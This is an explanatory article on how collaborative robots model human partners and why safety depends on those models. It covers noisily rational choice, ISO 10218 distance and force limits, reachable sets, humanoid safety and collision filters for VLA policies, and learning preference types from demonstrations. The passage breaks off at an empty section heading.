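# How robots learn models of the people they work with, and why safety depends on those models

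## What is a robot's model of a person, and what does it predict?

In human–robot collaboration, a person and a robot work in the same space toward the same goal. In a factory, the robot is usually an arm. Suppose an arm shares a bench with a worker who assembles gearboxes. The arm holds the housing and passes gears, while the worker takes screws from a bin on the left or a bin on the right. If the arm swings over the left bin just as the worker reaches into it, it hits the worker's hand. The arm could avoid this by stopping whenever the worker moves, but then little would get done. To keep working safely, the arm needs software that estimates where the hand will be a second from now.

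That estimate comes from a human model, the robot's description of how a person moves, chooses and reacts. In *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, Markkula and Dogar (2022) use "model" for any description of human behaviour, verbal or mathematical. The models that matter for safety are mostly mathematical and run inside the robot while it works. A robot can use such a model to infer things it can't see, such as a person's goal or where their attention is, from their visible movements. It can also predict how the person will respond to something it is about to do.

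### Four things a human model may contain

The simplest model of a person covers little besides movement. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) flew a small four-rotor drone around a walking person. The drone's software treated the person as a point on the floor that either stood still or moved at about one metre per second in some direction. A similar model of the worker at the bench would include the length of the arm, the speed of the hand and the ways the elbow can bend.

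A person's movement alone doesn't show where their hand is going, so many models also include a goal. Goals are hard to infer early because different tasks can start the same way. The first steps of assembling a chair look much like those of assembling a stool, as Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. Their robot receives a finite list of possible goals in advance, and they assume that the person pursues one of them without switching. Both assumptions can fail in a real workplace, for example when a worker bends down to pick up a dropped screw, which is probably not a goal on the list.

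Two workers with the same goal may still want different things from the robot. One likes the arm to offer the next gear unasked, while another wants it to wait until called. People rarely spell out these preferences. Ghose and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a robot for oatmeal without specifying the liquid, the toppings or the order of the steps. The robot could ask about each, but every question shifts work back to the person.

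The last part of the model is how the person reacts to the robot. In *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, Pandya and Liu (2022) simulate a person who is attracted to a goal and repelled by the robot, with the repulsion weakening as the person and robot move apart. They separate the robot's uncertainty about how the person moves in the environment ("intrinsic") from its uncertainty about how the person responds to the robot ("interactive"), because the robot can reduce the intrinsic uncertainty from a distance but must be close enough to affect the person to reduce the interactive uncertainty.

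Many models leave out how people react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this omission and argue that a person stepping aside can only help the drone. The simplification is cautious as long as people react by getting out of the way, but they don't always. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, note that a close, rapid approach can trigger an involuntary startle, and a startled hand may move in any direction, including into the robot arm's path. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) still lists as a future development models that predict a person's motion and forces in response to hypothetical robot actions.

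How much of this a robot needs depends on the job. Markkula and Dogar argue that a model should be most accurate about whatever most affects the outcome, and they compare two kitchen experiments. When a person and a robot made tea together, the outcome depended on how quickly the person understood the robot's motion, so a model of human limbs would have made no difference. In the other experiment, a robot handed over dishes from a rack, and a smooth handover depended on the limb model. Finding out which aspect matters takes separate research. Training a larger model on more data doesn't remove that need, because a machine-learned model can be accurate on average but poor at predicting the behaviour that determines whether someone gets hurt.

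### From behaviour to reward

Roboticists describe this in terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error to get a high score. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the worker's hand is, where the robot's arm is, and which screws are already in. An *action* is what someone does next. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each possible action. So a robot that has the worker's policy can predict the worker's next move.

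A *reward function* gives each state or action a numerical score for how much the worker supposedly likes it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, distinguishes reward from *value*, the total reward a person can expect to accumulate from some point onwards. Stretching across the bench for a full box of screws earns a low reward at that moment but may still have a high value, because it saves ten later reaches.

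The robot cannot see the worker's goal or reward function, so it holds a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possibility. *Think Fast and Far* (2026), a work on robot planning, defines the term for a robot unsure of its own state, but in a human model the uncertainty is usually about the person. Ghose and colleagues' robot starts with every goal equally likely and revises the probabilities after each action it observes.

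An engineer can write the reward function by hand, or the robot can infer it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and finds a good policy.

Gammelli and colleagues explain the appeal with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. If it only copied the expert's turns, it wouldn't know what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. It could instead infer that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that preference to streets it hasn't been shown. The same idea would let the arm at the bench predict a worker's reaches after someone has moved the bins.

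The usual method represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a reach and the twist of the wrist. The algorithm guesses the weights, computes the behaviour that would score best under them, compares it with the demonstrations, adjusts the weights and repeats. But many sets of weights fit the same behaviour. Setting every weight to zero always fits, because every action then scores the same. A worker who always takes screws from the left bin may dislike long reaches, prefer those screws or be keeping away from the robot's arm, and all three explanations predict the same choice until someone swaps the bins.

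The maximum-entropy method is a common way to choose among the candidates. It finds the distribution over behaviours that matches the demonstrated features on average and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Gammelli and colleagues show that in a setting without random events, the probability of a course of action under this distribution grows with the exponential of its total reward.

### The noisily rational formula

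The same exponential form gives the most common model of human choice in robotics, the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. In short, P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value). Written out in full for one action *a*:

P(a) = exp(β × value of a) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

In this model, people are exponentially more likely to choose an action as its value increases. The coefficient β sets how closely their behaviour follows the assumed values.

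Suppose the left bin is worth −1 to the worker and the right bin −2. Both values are negative because reaching takes effort, and the right bin's value is lower because it is farther away. The probability that the worker reaches left is then exp(−β) ÷ (exp(−β) + exp(−2β)), which simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β)).

| β | Left bin | Right bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 49% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
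| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At β = 0, the model predicts that the worker is equally likely to choose either bin. As β grows without limit, the predicted probability that the worker takes the better bin approaches 1. The traditional name for β is the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence, because a low β may mean that the robot's model has missed something about a sensible person.

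The robot can also use the formula to infer the type of gearbox from the worker's choice of bin. Suppose one type makes the left bin the better choice, as above, and a second type swaps the two values. The robot starts with a belief of 50% in each, and the worker reaches left. With β = 1, belief in the first type rises to 73%, and a second reach to the left raises it to 88%. With β = 5, a single reach raises it to 99.3%. With β = 0.05, the same reach raises it to only 51%. The effect of the same reach depends on how consistent the robot assumes the worker to be, and a robot that assumes too much consistency becomes nearly certain on very little evidence.

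Choices alone don't reveal β either. If the worker goes left 73 times in 100, the robot can infer only that β times the gap in value is about 1. The worker could have a mild preference and follow it steadily (a gap of 1 with β at 1), or have a strong preference and follow it erratically (a gap of 20 with β at 0.05).

*SHARP* (2021), a paper on planning around people, notes that the model came to robotics from cognitive science. *LESS is More* (2020) lists applications to mobile robots, driverless cars and robot arms. Researchers still use the formula. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), Lu, Bui and colleagues apply it to people walking among a robot's possible paths. In their example, a grocery shopper's possible goals are the items on the shelves, β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, and the robot keeps a joint belief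 over the goal and β.

The formula is attractive partly because it is simple, but its simplicity causes problems. *LESS is More* shows that predictions shift when someone adds options that hardly differ from those already there. If three identical bins side by side, each worth −2, replace the right bin, the predicted chance of a reach to the left at β = 1 falls from 73% to 48%, though nothing about the worker has changed. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) identifies another problem, which is that once the state is known, the formula's prediction doesn't depend on earlier actions. With the values and β fixed, the predicted chance of a reach to the left is still 73% after a worker has gone left twenty times in a row. The paper proposes a model that uses past actions to predict future ones, but the model still assumes that people are close to optimal most of the time, and it may do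 badly with a person who is far from optimal.

### What counts as safe

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as avoiding unsafe physical states of the robot and its environment. At the bench, these include every state in which the arm strikes, crushes or traps the worker hard enough to cause injury. Harmless contact can still count as safe. An arm that hands over a gear has to come within the worker's reach and may brush a finger. Pagliarani and colleagues require physical risk, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is, to stay within limits before, during and after contact. Those limits depend on the task and the user.

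An arm that freezes at every small movement is safe but inefficient. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots built only to avoid people may halt so often that collaboration becomes impossible. Pandya and Liu treat safety as a hard constraint, which the robot may not trade away, and efficiency as a soft one. In practice the two still conflict, because how freely the robot can move depends on what it predicts the person will do. An arm that allows for the hand to be almost anywhere can hardly move, while one that expects the hand at the left bin can work on the right. A human model therefore often improves efficiency first, by letting the robot come closer to the person than it could if it guarded against every possible movement. If the prediction is wrong, the robot has already given up that extra distance.

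A person's feeling of safety is also distinct from their physical safety. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot that never causes a hazard can still feel unsafe, for instance because its user could not tell how it would respond to a command. Feeling safe around a hazardous robot is more dangerous. Pagliarani and colleagues report that people often see soft robots as gentle and trustworthy, although softness alone does not limit the force a robot applies. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) classifies collisions and contact forces under "action safety" and people's perceptions under "human-centered safety". A questionnaire in which workers call the arm comfortable to work with is evidence only about human-centered safety.

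Pandya and Liu start from the premise that a robot "can only stay safe with respect to its own model of the human". Their controller includes a safety filter, which changes any command that would lead to an unsafe state. It keeps the robot at a minimum distance from the person with a probability of at least 99.7%, provided the robot has correctly estimated the size of its own prediction errors. If the real worker is more erratic than the estimate allows, the 99.7% applies only to the robot's model of the worker. Fisac and colleagues likewise write that any theoretical guarantee is tied to the model behind it.

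Neither work sets out to prove the premise, and Pandya and Liu's experiments are simulations without real people. The strength of the premise depends on what counts as a model. If assuming a maximum speed for a human hand is enough, the premise is almost trivially true, since no robot could keep clear of a person who might be anywhere an instant later. If "model" means a learned account of goals, preferences and reactions, the premise is a much stronger claim and could well be false, since a light, padded arm does less damage whether or not the robot guessed the right bin. The following sections test the premise, beginning with robots that predict as little about the person as they can.

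## How safe can a robot be without predicting the person?

The arm at the gearbox bench can avoid injuring the worker without guessing their goals or preferences, such as which bin they want. It can keep far enough away to stop in time whatever the worker's hand does, or it can move so gently that a collision causes no injury. Industrial safety standards include both approaches.

There is a good case for keeping learned models out of the safety calculation altogether. Accidents often begin with something rare in a model's training data, such as a worker tripping or lunging for a housing that is sliding off the bench. An upper limit on how fast a human hand can move covers the lunge as well as the ordinary reach, and it applies to every worker, whatever their preferences about how the arm helps. An inspector can also measure how long the arm takes to stop and how hard it presses on a force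 gauge, but can't measure in the same way whether a model will correctly guess a new worker's intentions.

### Distance and force in the ISO standards

The main international standard for such workplaces is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation with its gripper, workpieces and program. In February 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 edition of Part 2 with one that includes most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people (ISO, 2025). The 2025 revision of Part 1 also includes some of this material, according to The Robot Report. The American National Standards Institute still sells the older specification in a package with the two new standards, *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*, and ISO still calls it a complement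 to Part 2.

The new Part 2 doesn't use the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, engineers can verify only a whole application as collaborative, not a robot on its own. For example, the same slow arm is more likely to injure someone with a screwdriver blade attached than with a rubber gripper.

In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track the gap between person and robot, and the robot slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but restricts how hard the robot may press or strike. An installer who claims to meet the standard has to follow the annex on separation distance, which is normative, while the annex with the contact limits is informative, meaning it is guidance.

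The contact limits differ between a lasting squeeze, as when the arm traps a hand against the bench, and a brief blow to a hand that is free to recoil. Pagliarani and colleagues explain that researchers commonly use controlled impacts and slow compression tests to estimate what a body can tolerate. They express the remaining safety margin as 1 minus the contact force divided by the allowed force. For example, if the arm presses with 90 newtons on a spot where the limit is 120, the margin is 0.25. At 150 newtons the margin is −0.25, which means the force exceeds the limit. Clamping and sharp tools need further criteria.

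Unlike prediction, force limiting still works when the cameras have missed the worker completely, but it restricts the robot's speed and payload. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so an arm that has to stay harmless while carrying a heavy housing must move slowly all the time, even when the worker is away.

### A worked protective distance

Keeping a distance lets the robot move fast while nobody is near. The usual formula adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot has come to a standstill:

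protective distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + allowances

Suppose a person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace, while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and then 0.3 s to stop at constant deceleration. In those 0.4 s the person covers 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before it starts to brake and 0.15 m while braking, because its average speed during braking is 0.5 m/s. Together they cover 0.89 m. The allowances are added to this, to cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and the distance a hand can reach past the point where the sensors first register someone.

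The table repeats the calculation for a slower robot with the same brakes and for a person who runs.

| Person's speed | Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Robot's travel while braking | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.89 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.025 m | 0.009 m | 0.31 m |
| 3 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 1.45 m |

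Most of the 0.89 m is the distance the person travels. Slowing the robot to a quarter of its speed cuts the total by almost two thirds, mainly because the robot stops sooner, so the person has less time to reach it.

This works well for someone who occasionally crosses the floor. At the gearbox bench, where the worker's hands are within half a metre of the arm for most of the shift, an arm that needed 0.89 m of clearance would hardly ever move. To keep working, it would have to move very slowly, or its installer would have to rely on force limits.

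### Reachable sets and the stopped robot

The protective distance covers only the case where the person heads straight for the robot. A robot that plans a whole path needs to know everywhere the person might be when it reaches each point on that path. Engineers call this the *reachable set*, meaning all the positions someone could occupy by a given time under stated limits on speed or action.

If a person on an open floor can turn instantly and walk at up to 1.6 m/s, their reachable set is a disc whose radius grows by 1.6 m every second. Its area is π × (1.6 × time)², so it quadruples when the time doubles, from about 8 m² after one second to about 32 m² after two.

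A person standing in the middle of a workshop bay measuring five metres by six could be almost anywhere in it two seconds later. A robot that only accepts paths outside the person's reachable set will find none that lasts two seconds, so it stays where it is. It does so even if the person isn't in its way and doesn't intend to be, because it can't rule out that they will move there.

One remedy is to look less far ahead. If the robot always has a stopping manoeuvre ready, it only needs to check for collisions up to the moment it would come to rest. With the example's stopping time of 0.4 s, the reachable set shrinks to about 1.3 m². The robot can then start along a path that might become blocked, because it can still stop if that happens.

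That helps on an open floor, but much less at the bench. Suppose the worker's hand rests midway between the two bins, half a metre from each. At 1.6 m/s it can reach either one in 0.31 s, which is less time than the arm needs to react and stop. So the arm must keep away from both bins for as long as the hand stays there, even if the worker has reached for the left bin every time this morning. This is the constant halting that Pagliarani and colleagues warn of. Methods that use predictions to narrow the worst case try to let the arm work in some of the space it would otherwise have to avoid.

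### The human model that remains

A worst-case method still contains a small human model, because it assumes that people move no faster than 1.6 m/s. If someone runs at 3 m/s, the protective distance needs to be 1.45 m, so a robot that keeps 0.89 m is more than half a metre too close. An engineer can assume the higher speed instead, but then the reachable set after one second grows from 8 m² to 28 m².

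The method also assumes that the sensors detect the person. If a pallet hides someone from every sensor, the robot computes no reachable set for them and will plan its path as if they weren't there. Pagliarani and colleagues list loss of observability and delayed feedback among the ways active safety fails, and neither involves guessing the person's goals.

Involuntary movement is harder to bound. The disc allows for a change of direction at any moment, so a startled sideways step at up to 1.6 m/s stays inside it. Shrinking the disc, for instance by assuming that a walking person can't reverse at once, gives the robot more room. But such assumptions describe deliberate walking, so a stumble or flinch is more likely to carry the person outside the smaller disc. Arms and hands need separate limits because a hand can shoot out while the feet stay still.

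Pandya and Liu's premise therefore holds even here, but only in its weak form, where a few physical limits count as a model. An engineer who is unsure of one of those limits can choose a more cautious value. When the guess is whether the person will go to the left or right bin next, the only cautious choice is to allow for both, which means using the reachable set again. Force limiting needs no assumption about where people go, but it does need assumptions about how much force a body can take. That amount differs between people, and ISO 10218-2 applies only where the people near the robot are working adults.

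### Humanoids that stop, step aside or kneel

All of this assumes that a stopped robot is safe. That is mostly true of an arm on a bench, but a two-legged robot has to balance actively to stay upright, and if it loses power it may fall on the person it stopped for.

In mid-2026 ISO listed ISO 25785-1, the standard for such machines, as a committee draft under consultation. The draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels, and only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A planned second part will cover installing these robots for particular jobs. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. ISO 10218-2 is not a substitute, because it leaves out the hazards that come from mounting a robot on a mobile platform. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday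 Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research was slow to adopt the key safety standards.

Companies have therefore started by putting robots behind barriers. Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that the third-generation Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop, and that the humanoids the company had deployed worked behind physical barriers. A barrier is the most complete way to avoid having to predict people, but it also prevents the robot from working with them.

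In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot it intends for work close to people. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) called this a milestone for the industry. When the robot detects someone nearby, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in the company's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Kneeling has a mechanical use, since it leaves the robot less far to fall, though the headline describes it as fear. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

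To stop or kneel, a robot needs to know little more than that a person is there and roughly how near they are. Moving aside requires a bit more knowledge, since the robot has to choose a side and the person may choose the same one. In every case the robot has to detect the person early enough to finish the manoeuvre, and kneeling probably takes longer than the 0.3 s in which the example arm stops. At an approach speed of 1.6 m/s, the robot has to detect the person 1.6 m farther away for each extra second the manoeuvre takes.

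Agility is building Digit's detection of people partly on Halos for Robotics, a safety platform from the chip company Nvidia. Nvidia says the robot's computer, IGX Thor, has a separate safety processor with its own power and clock, so the processor can keep working if the main AI software fails. An Nvidia laboratory inspects how Agility has integrated the safety software before an outside body decides on certification.

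Digit carries its sensors on board, but Halos also has a version that monitors the workplace through fixed cameras and signals the robot to stop or change speed. Nvidia's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can misidentify the walls and cargo as obstacles, which slows it to a crawl. If the cameras show that the forklift is inside and nobody is in the loading area, the system temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety functions. It switches them back on when a worker steps into the area or when the camera images no longer resemble the training data, for example because a light has gone out.

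The design recovers efficiency without predicting anybody's behaviour, because it detects only whether a person is present. This also concentrates the risk in detection. If the cameras miss a worker while the onboard functions are muted, that worker loses a layer of protection the forklift would otherwise have provided. Nvidia writes that safety and productivity "are no longer in tension", which may be fair for an empty loading area. At the gearbox bench somebody is always present, so such a system would never find the area clear.

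### Keep-out filters for pretrained policies

Robots increasingly use a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the banana" into motor commands. The policy learns from demonstrations and isn't guaranteed to avoid obstacles. Several groups have therefore added a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter changes a command only as much as needed to keep the robot out of a forbidden region, and the policy doesn't need to be retrained.

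Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Depth sensors mark which small cells of the workspace contain something. The software uses this map to compute a safety value that is zero on the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. The filter keeps that value positive at hundreds of points across the arm and the object it holds. The team tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks with added obstacles, using a pretrained policy called π0.5. They compared it with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the gripper, and ran each method for 1,600 episodes.

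| | Episodes without collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as the older filter but completed fewer tasks overall, so the two completed about as many tasks safely. In the tasks that vary the object to pick up, the completion rate fell from 49.5% with the policy alone to 39.0% with VLPSA. Some failures arose because the policy kept trying to grasp an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In these cases the arm, like a stopped robot, avoided a collision but didn't finish the task.

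The hazards in SafeLIBERO are objects placed near the target or along the path to it. The benchmark includes no people, so the 91.2% doesn't measure how the filter copes with someone who reaches in or steps back. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real arm. A person and a ball repeatedly got in the arm's way while it put a banana in a bowl twice, and it stayed clear of them. This shows that the filter can work around a moving person, but one continuous trial can't establish how often it would fail. The guarantee also holds only if the sensors never underestimate an obstacle's size and the obstacle doesn't move too fast for the sensing or for the arm's own speed limits. The map updates 40 times a second, and between updates a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 4 cm.

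Moving hazards are harder to avoid, even when they are slow. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) used the same simulated scenes but moved the obstacles along preset paths at 50 mm/s, with one stationary condition for comparison. The filter reduced collisions from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%. On a small real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. A person walking at 1.6 m/s is 32 times as fast as the simulated obstacles. The tracker measures the hazard's position about every quarter of a second, and a hand moving at walking speed covers 40 cm in that time. When the filter can't find a command that satisfies its constraints, it lets the policy's original command through. Agarwal acknowledges this and presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result rather than a guarantee. Near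 a person, the sensible default would be to stop when no safe command exists.

Geometric checks also can't distinguish a permitted movement from a forbidden one when the two look alike. In *CSF*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) instructed a Unitree G1 humanoid to punch forward. Their filter allows the punch when the camera shows an object in front of the robot. If a person comes into view, even after the movement has begun, the filter redirects the rest of the motion to something harmless. Across four motion-generating networks, it reduced dangerous events by up to 90% and left 88–100% of harmless motions intact. The filter needs to recognise that a person is there, but it doesn't predict what the person will do next.

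A designer could also drop the fixed geometry and train a network to predict which actions are safe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this in simulation, again with objects as the hazards. The policy proposed up to 16 candidate actions at each decision, and the filter had to pick a safe one. When the filter could test the candidates in an exact copy of the simulator, the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 25.7 points on the main benchmarks. Learned safety models did far worse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored up to 0.864 at recognising dangerous situations, but only 0.551 to 0.560 at ranking the candidates within a single situation. One model that was not given the candidate actions recognised danger as well as the best of the others, which suggests that the models had learned what a risky scene looks like but very little about which action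 makes it worse.

Better training data might narrow that gap, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe candidates. But the simulator that did so well was exact, and no equally exact simulator exists for people. In one set of tasks, errors of about 3 mm in object positions removed 70% of the simulator's benefit, and no one can reproduce the state of a worker at a bench in simulation nearly that precisely.

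## How does a robot learn a partner's preferences from joint work?

A robot arm that allows for every possible hand movement has to stay away from both bins. It could do more if it had a model of how its partner likes to share the job. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot that infers this preference using recordings of earlier workers. In the main task, a person places three screws and the robot drills each one.

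Researchers have observed that people's preferences vary a great deal in detail but reflect a few broad strategies. If that holds, a robot can learn the strategies once and then only has to find out which one a new worker follows. That takes far less data than modelling every worker from scratch.

### Sorting recordings into human types

The robot learns from *joint-action demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of two partners' actions on a shared task. Each sequence includes the robot's part, done the way the person would like. Researchers can get these recordings by watching two people work together or, as here, by having the person temporarily do the robot's job. A *human type* in this work is a preference about what the robot should do, such as when it should start drilling.

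An algorithm sorts the sequences into types. It describes each type by a *transition matrix*, a table of how often each action follows each other action. The algorithm starts with random tables and assigns every sequence to the table that makes it most probable. It then makes new tables by recounting the transitions within each group, and repeats both steps until no sequence changes group. A bad random start can lead to a poor grouping, so the team ran the algorithm 20 times for each number of types.

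More types generally fit the recordings better, and in the extreme every sequence could have its own. To choose the number, the team used the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for each extra parameter:

score = log-likelihood − (K ÷ 2) × log n

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recordings, K is the number of free parameters, and n is the number of sequences. The team chose the number of types that gave the highest score.

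If the recordings distinguish six actions (placing or drilling at each of three positions), each type's table has 6 × 5 = 30 free parameters. With 54 sequences, the penalty for an extra type is then 15 × log 54, or about 60, so the extra type has to make the recordings about e⁶⁰ times as probable to offset it. Three short recordings of one worker with an unusual style will rarely be enough, and the algorithm will usually group that worker with a more common type. The team also tried only two to ten types, so the method could not have found that everybody worked the same way.

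### Placing and drilling, worked through

Write P for placing a screw and D for drilling one. One worker likes to place all the screws before any drilling, which gives PPPDDD. Another likes the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in, which gives PDPDPD. If each sequence forms its own type, counting the transitions gives these probabilities:

| Transition | PPPDDD type | PDPDPD type |
|---|---|---|
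| P, then P | 2/3 | 0 |
| P, then D | 1/3 | 1 |
| D, then P | 0 | 1 |
| D, then D | 1 | 0 |

The probability of a sequence is the product of its transition probabilities. For PPPDDD under its own type, that is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1 × 1, or about 15%. The figure is low because the table doesn't include how many screws are already in, so it also allows for a worker who places one screw and then wants drilling to begin. The same sequence has probability zero under the other type, so a robot that sees PPPDDD can identify the worker's type with certainty.

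A new worker then demonstrates PPDPDD, keeping one screw ahead of the drill, which is a sensible way to work. But the sequence contains a D followed by a P, which never happens in the PPPDDD type, and two Ps in a row, which never happens in the PDPDPD type. Its probability is therefore zero under both types, and the robot would have to divide zero by zero to work out how likely each type is.

A common repair is to add one imaginary observation of every transition before calculating the probabilities. The formula that Nikolaidis and colleagues give uses the raw counts, without this step. With it, and starting from even odds, the robot's belief changes as follows while it reads PPDPDD:

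| Transition observed | Probability under PPPDDD type | Probability under PDPDPD type | Belief in PPPDDD type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| P, then P | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| P, then D | 0.40 | 0.80 | 60% |
| D, then P | 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| P, then D | 0.40 | 0.80 | 20% |
| D, then D | 0.75 | 0.25 | 43% |

After watching a complete demonstration by a worker who belongs to neither type, the robot ends up at 43% and 57%, much as if it had barely watched the worker. It can't represent the possibility that the worker fits neither type, because its probabilities have to add up to 100% over the types on its list.

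*Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks* (2021) groups workers by both high-level and finer preferences, using recordings of 20 people assembling an IKEA bookcase. Combining the two levels covers more working styles than a single list of the same length, but a worker can still fit none of the combinations.

### Planning with a hidden type

For each type, the robot infers a reward function from that type's sequences, using the guess-and-compare loop of inverse reinforcement learning. The team averaged the weights from the second half of the loop because the early guesses are poor. The robot then uses the resulting reward function to score its own actions. For the PPPDDD type, drilling before the third screw is in should score badly.

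The robot then plans with a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, a planning model in which the robot can see part of the situation and has to infer the rest. Here it can see the task step, meaning which screws are in and which holes are drilled. It can't see the human type, so it holds a belief over the types. After each step it updates that belief:

new belief in a type ∝ P(observation, given that type and the new step) × sum over the old types of [P(new step, given the old type) × P(change from the old type to that type) × old belief in the old type]

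All these probabilities also depend on the robot's last action. If people never change type, the formula reduces to the calculation in the table above, where the robot multiplies its old belief in each type by the probability of what happened if the person were that type, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The belief matters because a mistake may be worse with one type than with the other. Suppose drilling straight after the first screw gains 1 point if the worker is of the PDPDPD type and loses 3 if they are of the PPPDDD type, while waiting scores 0. At a belief of 43% in the PPPDDD type, drilling is worth 0.57 × 1 − 0.43 × 3, or about −0.7, so the robot waits. It drills only once that belief falls below 25%. Waiting can also be useful because the worker's next move is further evidence, and the planner accounts for this when it looks several steps ahead. An exact solution would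 take too much computation, so the team's solver works out a good policy for a sample of the beliefs the robot could reach.

### What the experiments tested

Eighteen people gave three demonstrations each, for a total of 54 sequences. The team repeatedly left one person out and had the algorithm learn the types from the other 17. It found two types every time, matching PPPDDD and PDPDPD. An expert who didn't know how the algorithm worked labelled the types "safe" and "efficient" and sorted the participants by hand. On average, the algorithm's sorting matched the expert's 96.5% of the time.

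Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the high figure to a clear difference between the two groups, so it may not hold for jobs where working styles overlap. The recorded work was also less collaborative than it sounds. The robot placed the screws while the person drilled, and the robot's order of actions matched the person's own only 88% of the time.

The team also claims that the robot still works well when people depart from their demonstrations. Participants rarely did this, so the team simulated it. At each step, a simulated worker made a random placement with some probability and otherwise did what the real participant had done. As the randomness increased, a robot that had learned only from that participant collected less reward, while the type-based robot did as well as before. The type-based robot had learned from everyone in the type, so it had a usable reward function for situations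 the individual had never demonstrated.

But the random moves changed only *which* screw went in next, and the types didn't depend on the order of the screws. The simulation therefore tests a worker of a known type who reaches for an unexpected hole, not someone like the PPDPDD worker, who wants the drilling done differently.

In a second task, the robot held a large box while a person refinished its two sides. Recordings from six people showed two types of worker, those who started on the left side and those who started on the right. The robot inferred the person's type during the work from the position of their hand, using probabilities the team had set manually. In the run the paper describes, the person first moved right, and the robot waited. When the person moved left, the robot became confident enough to turn the left side toward them.

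*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tested the box task on 36 new people and analysed the results of 30. Each participant worked with a robot that used the learned rewards, one that used an expert's hand-written rewards, and one that they commanded by voice. The task took 102.8 seconds on average with the learned rewards, 111.4 with the expert's and 107.4 by voice, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Times varied much less with the learned rewards than by voice (a standard deviation of 8 seconds against 33), which makes production easier to schedule. The learned model saved time when people struggled to work out how the box should move, but it was slower than voice control when a few commands were enough.

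Several participants said they would rather stay in control. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that earlier research found the same tension. Grouping users by preference sped up assembly, but people felt that fully autonomous help took away some of their agency.

### Learning by swapping roles

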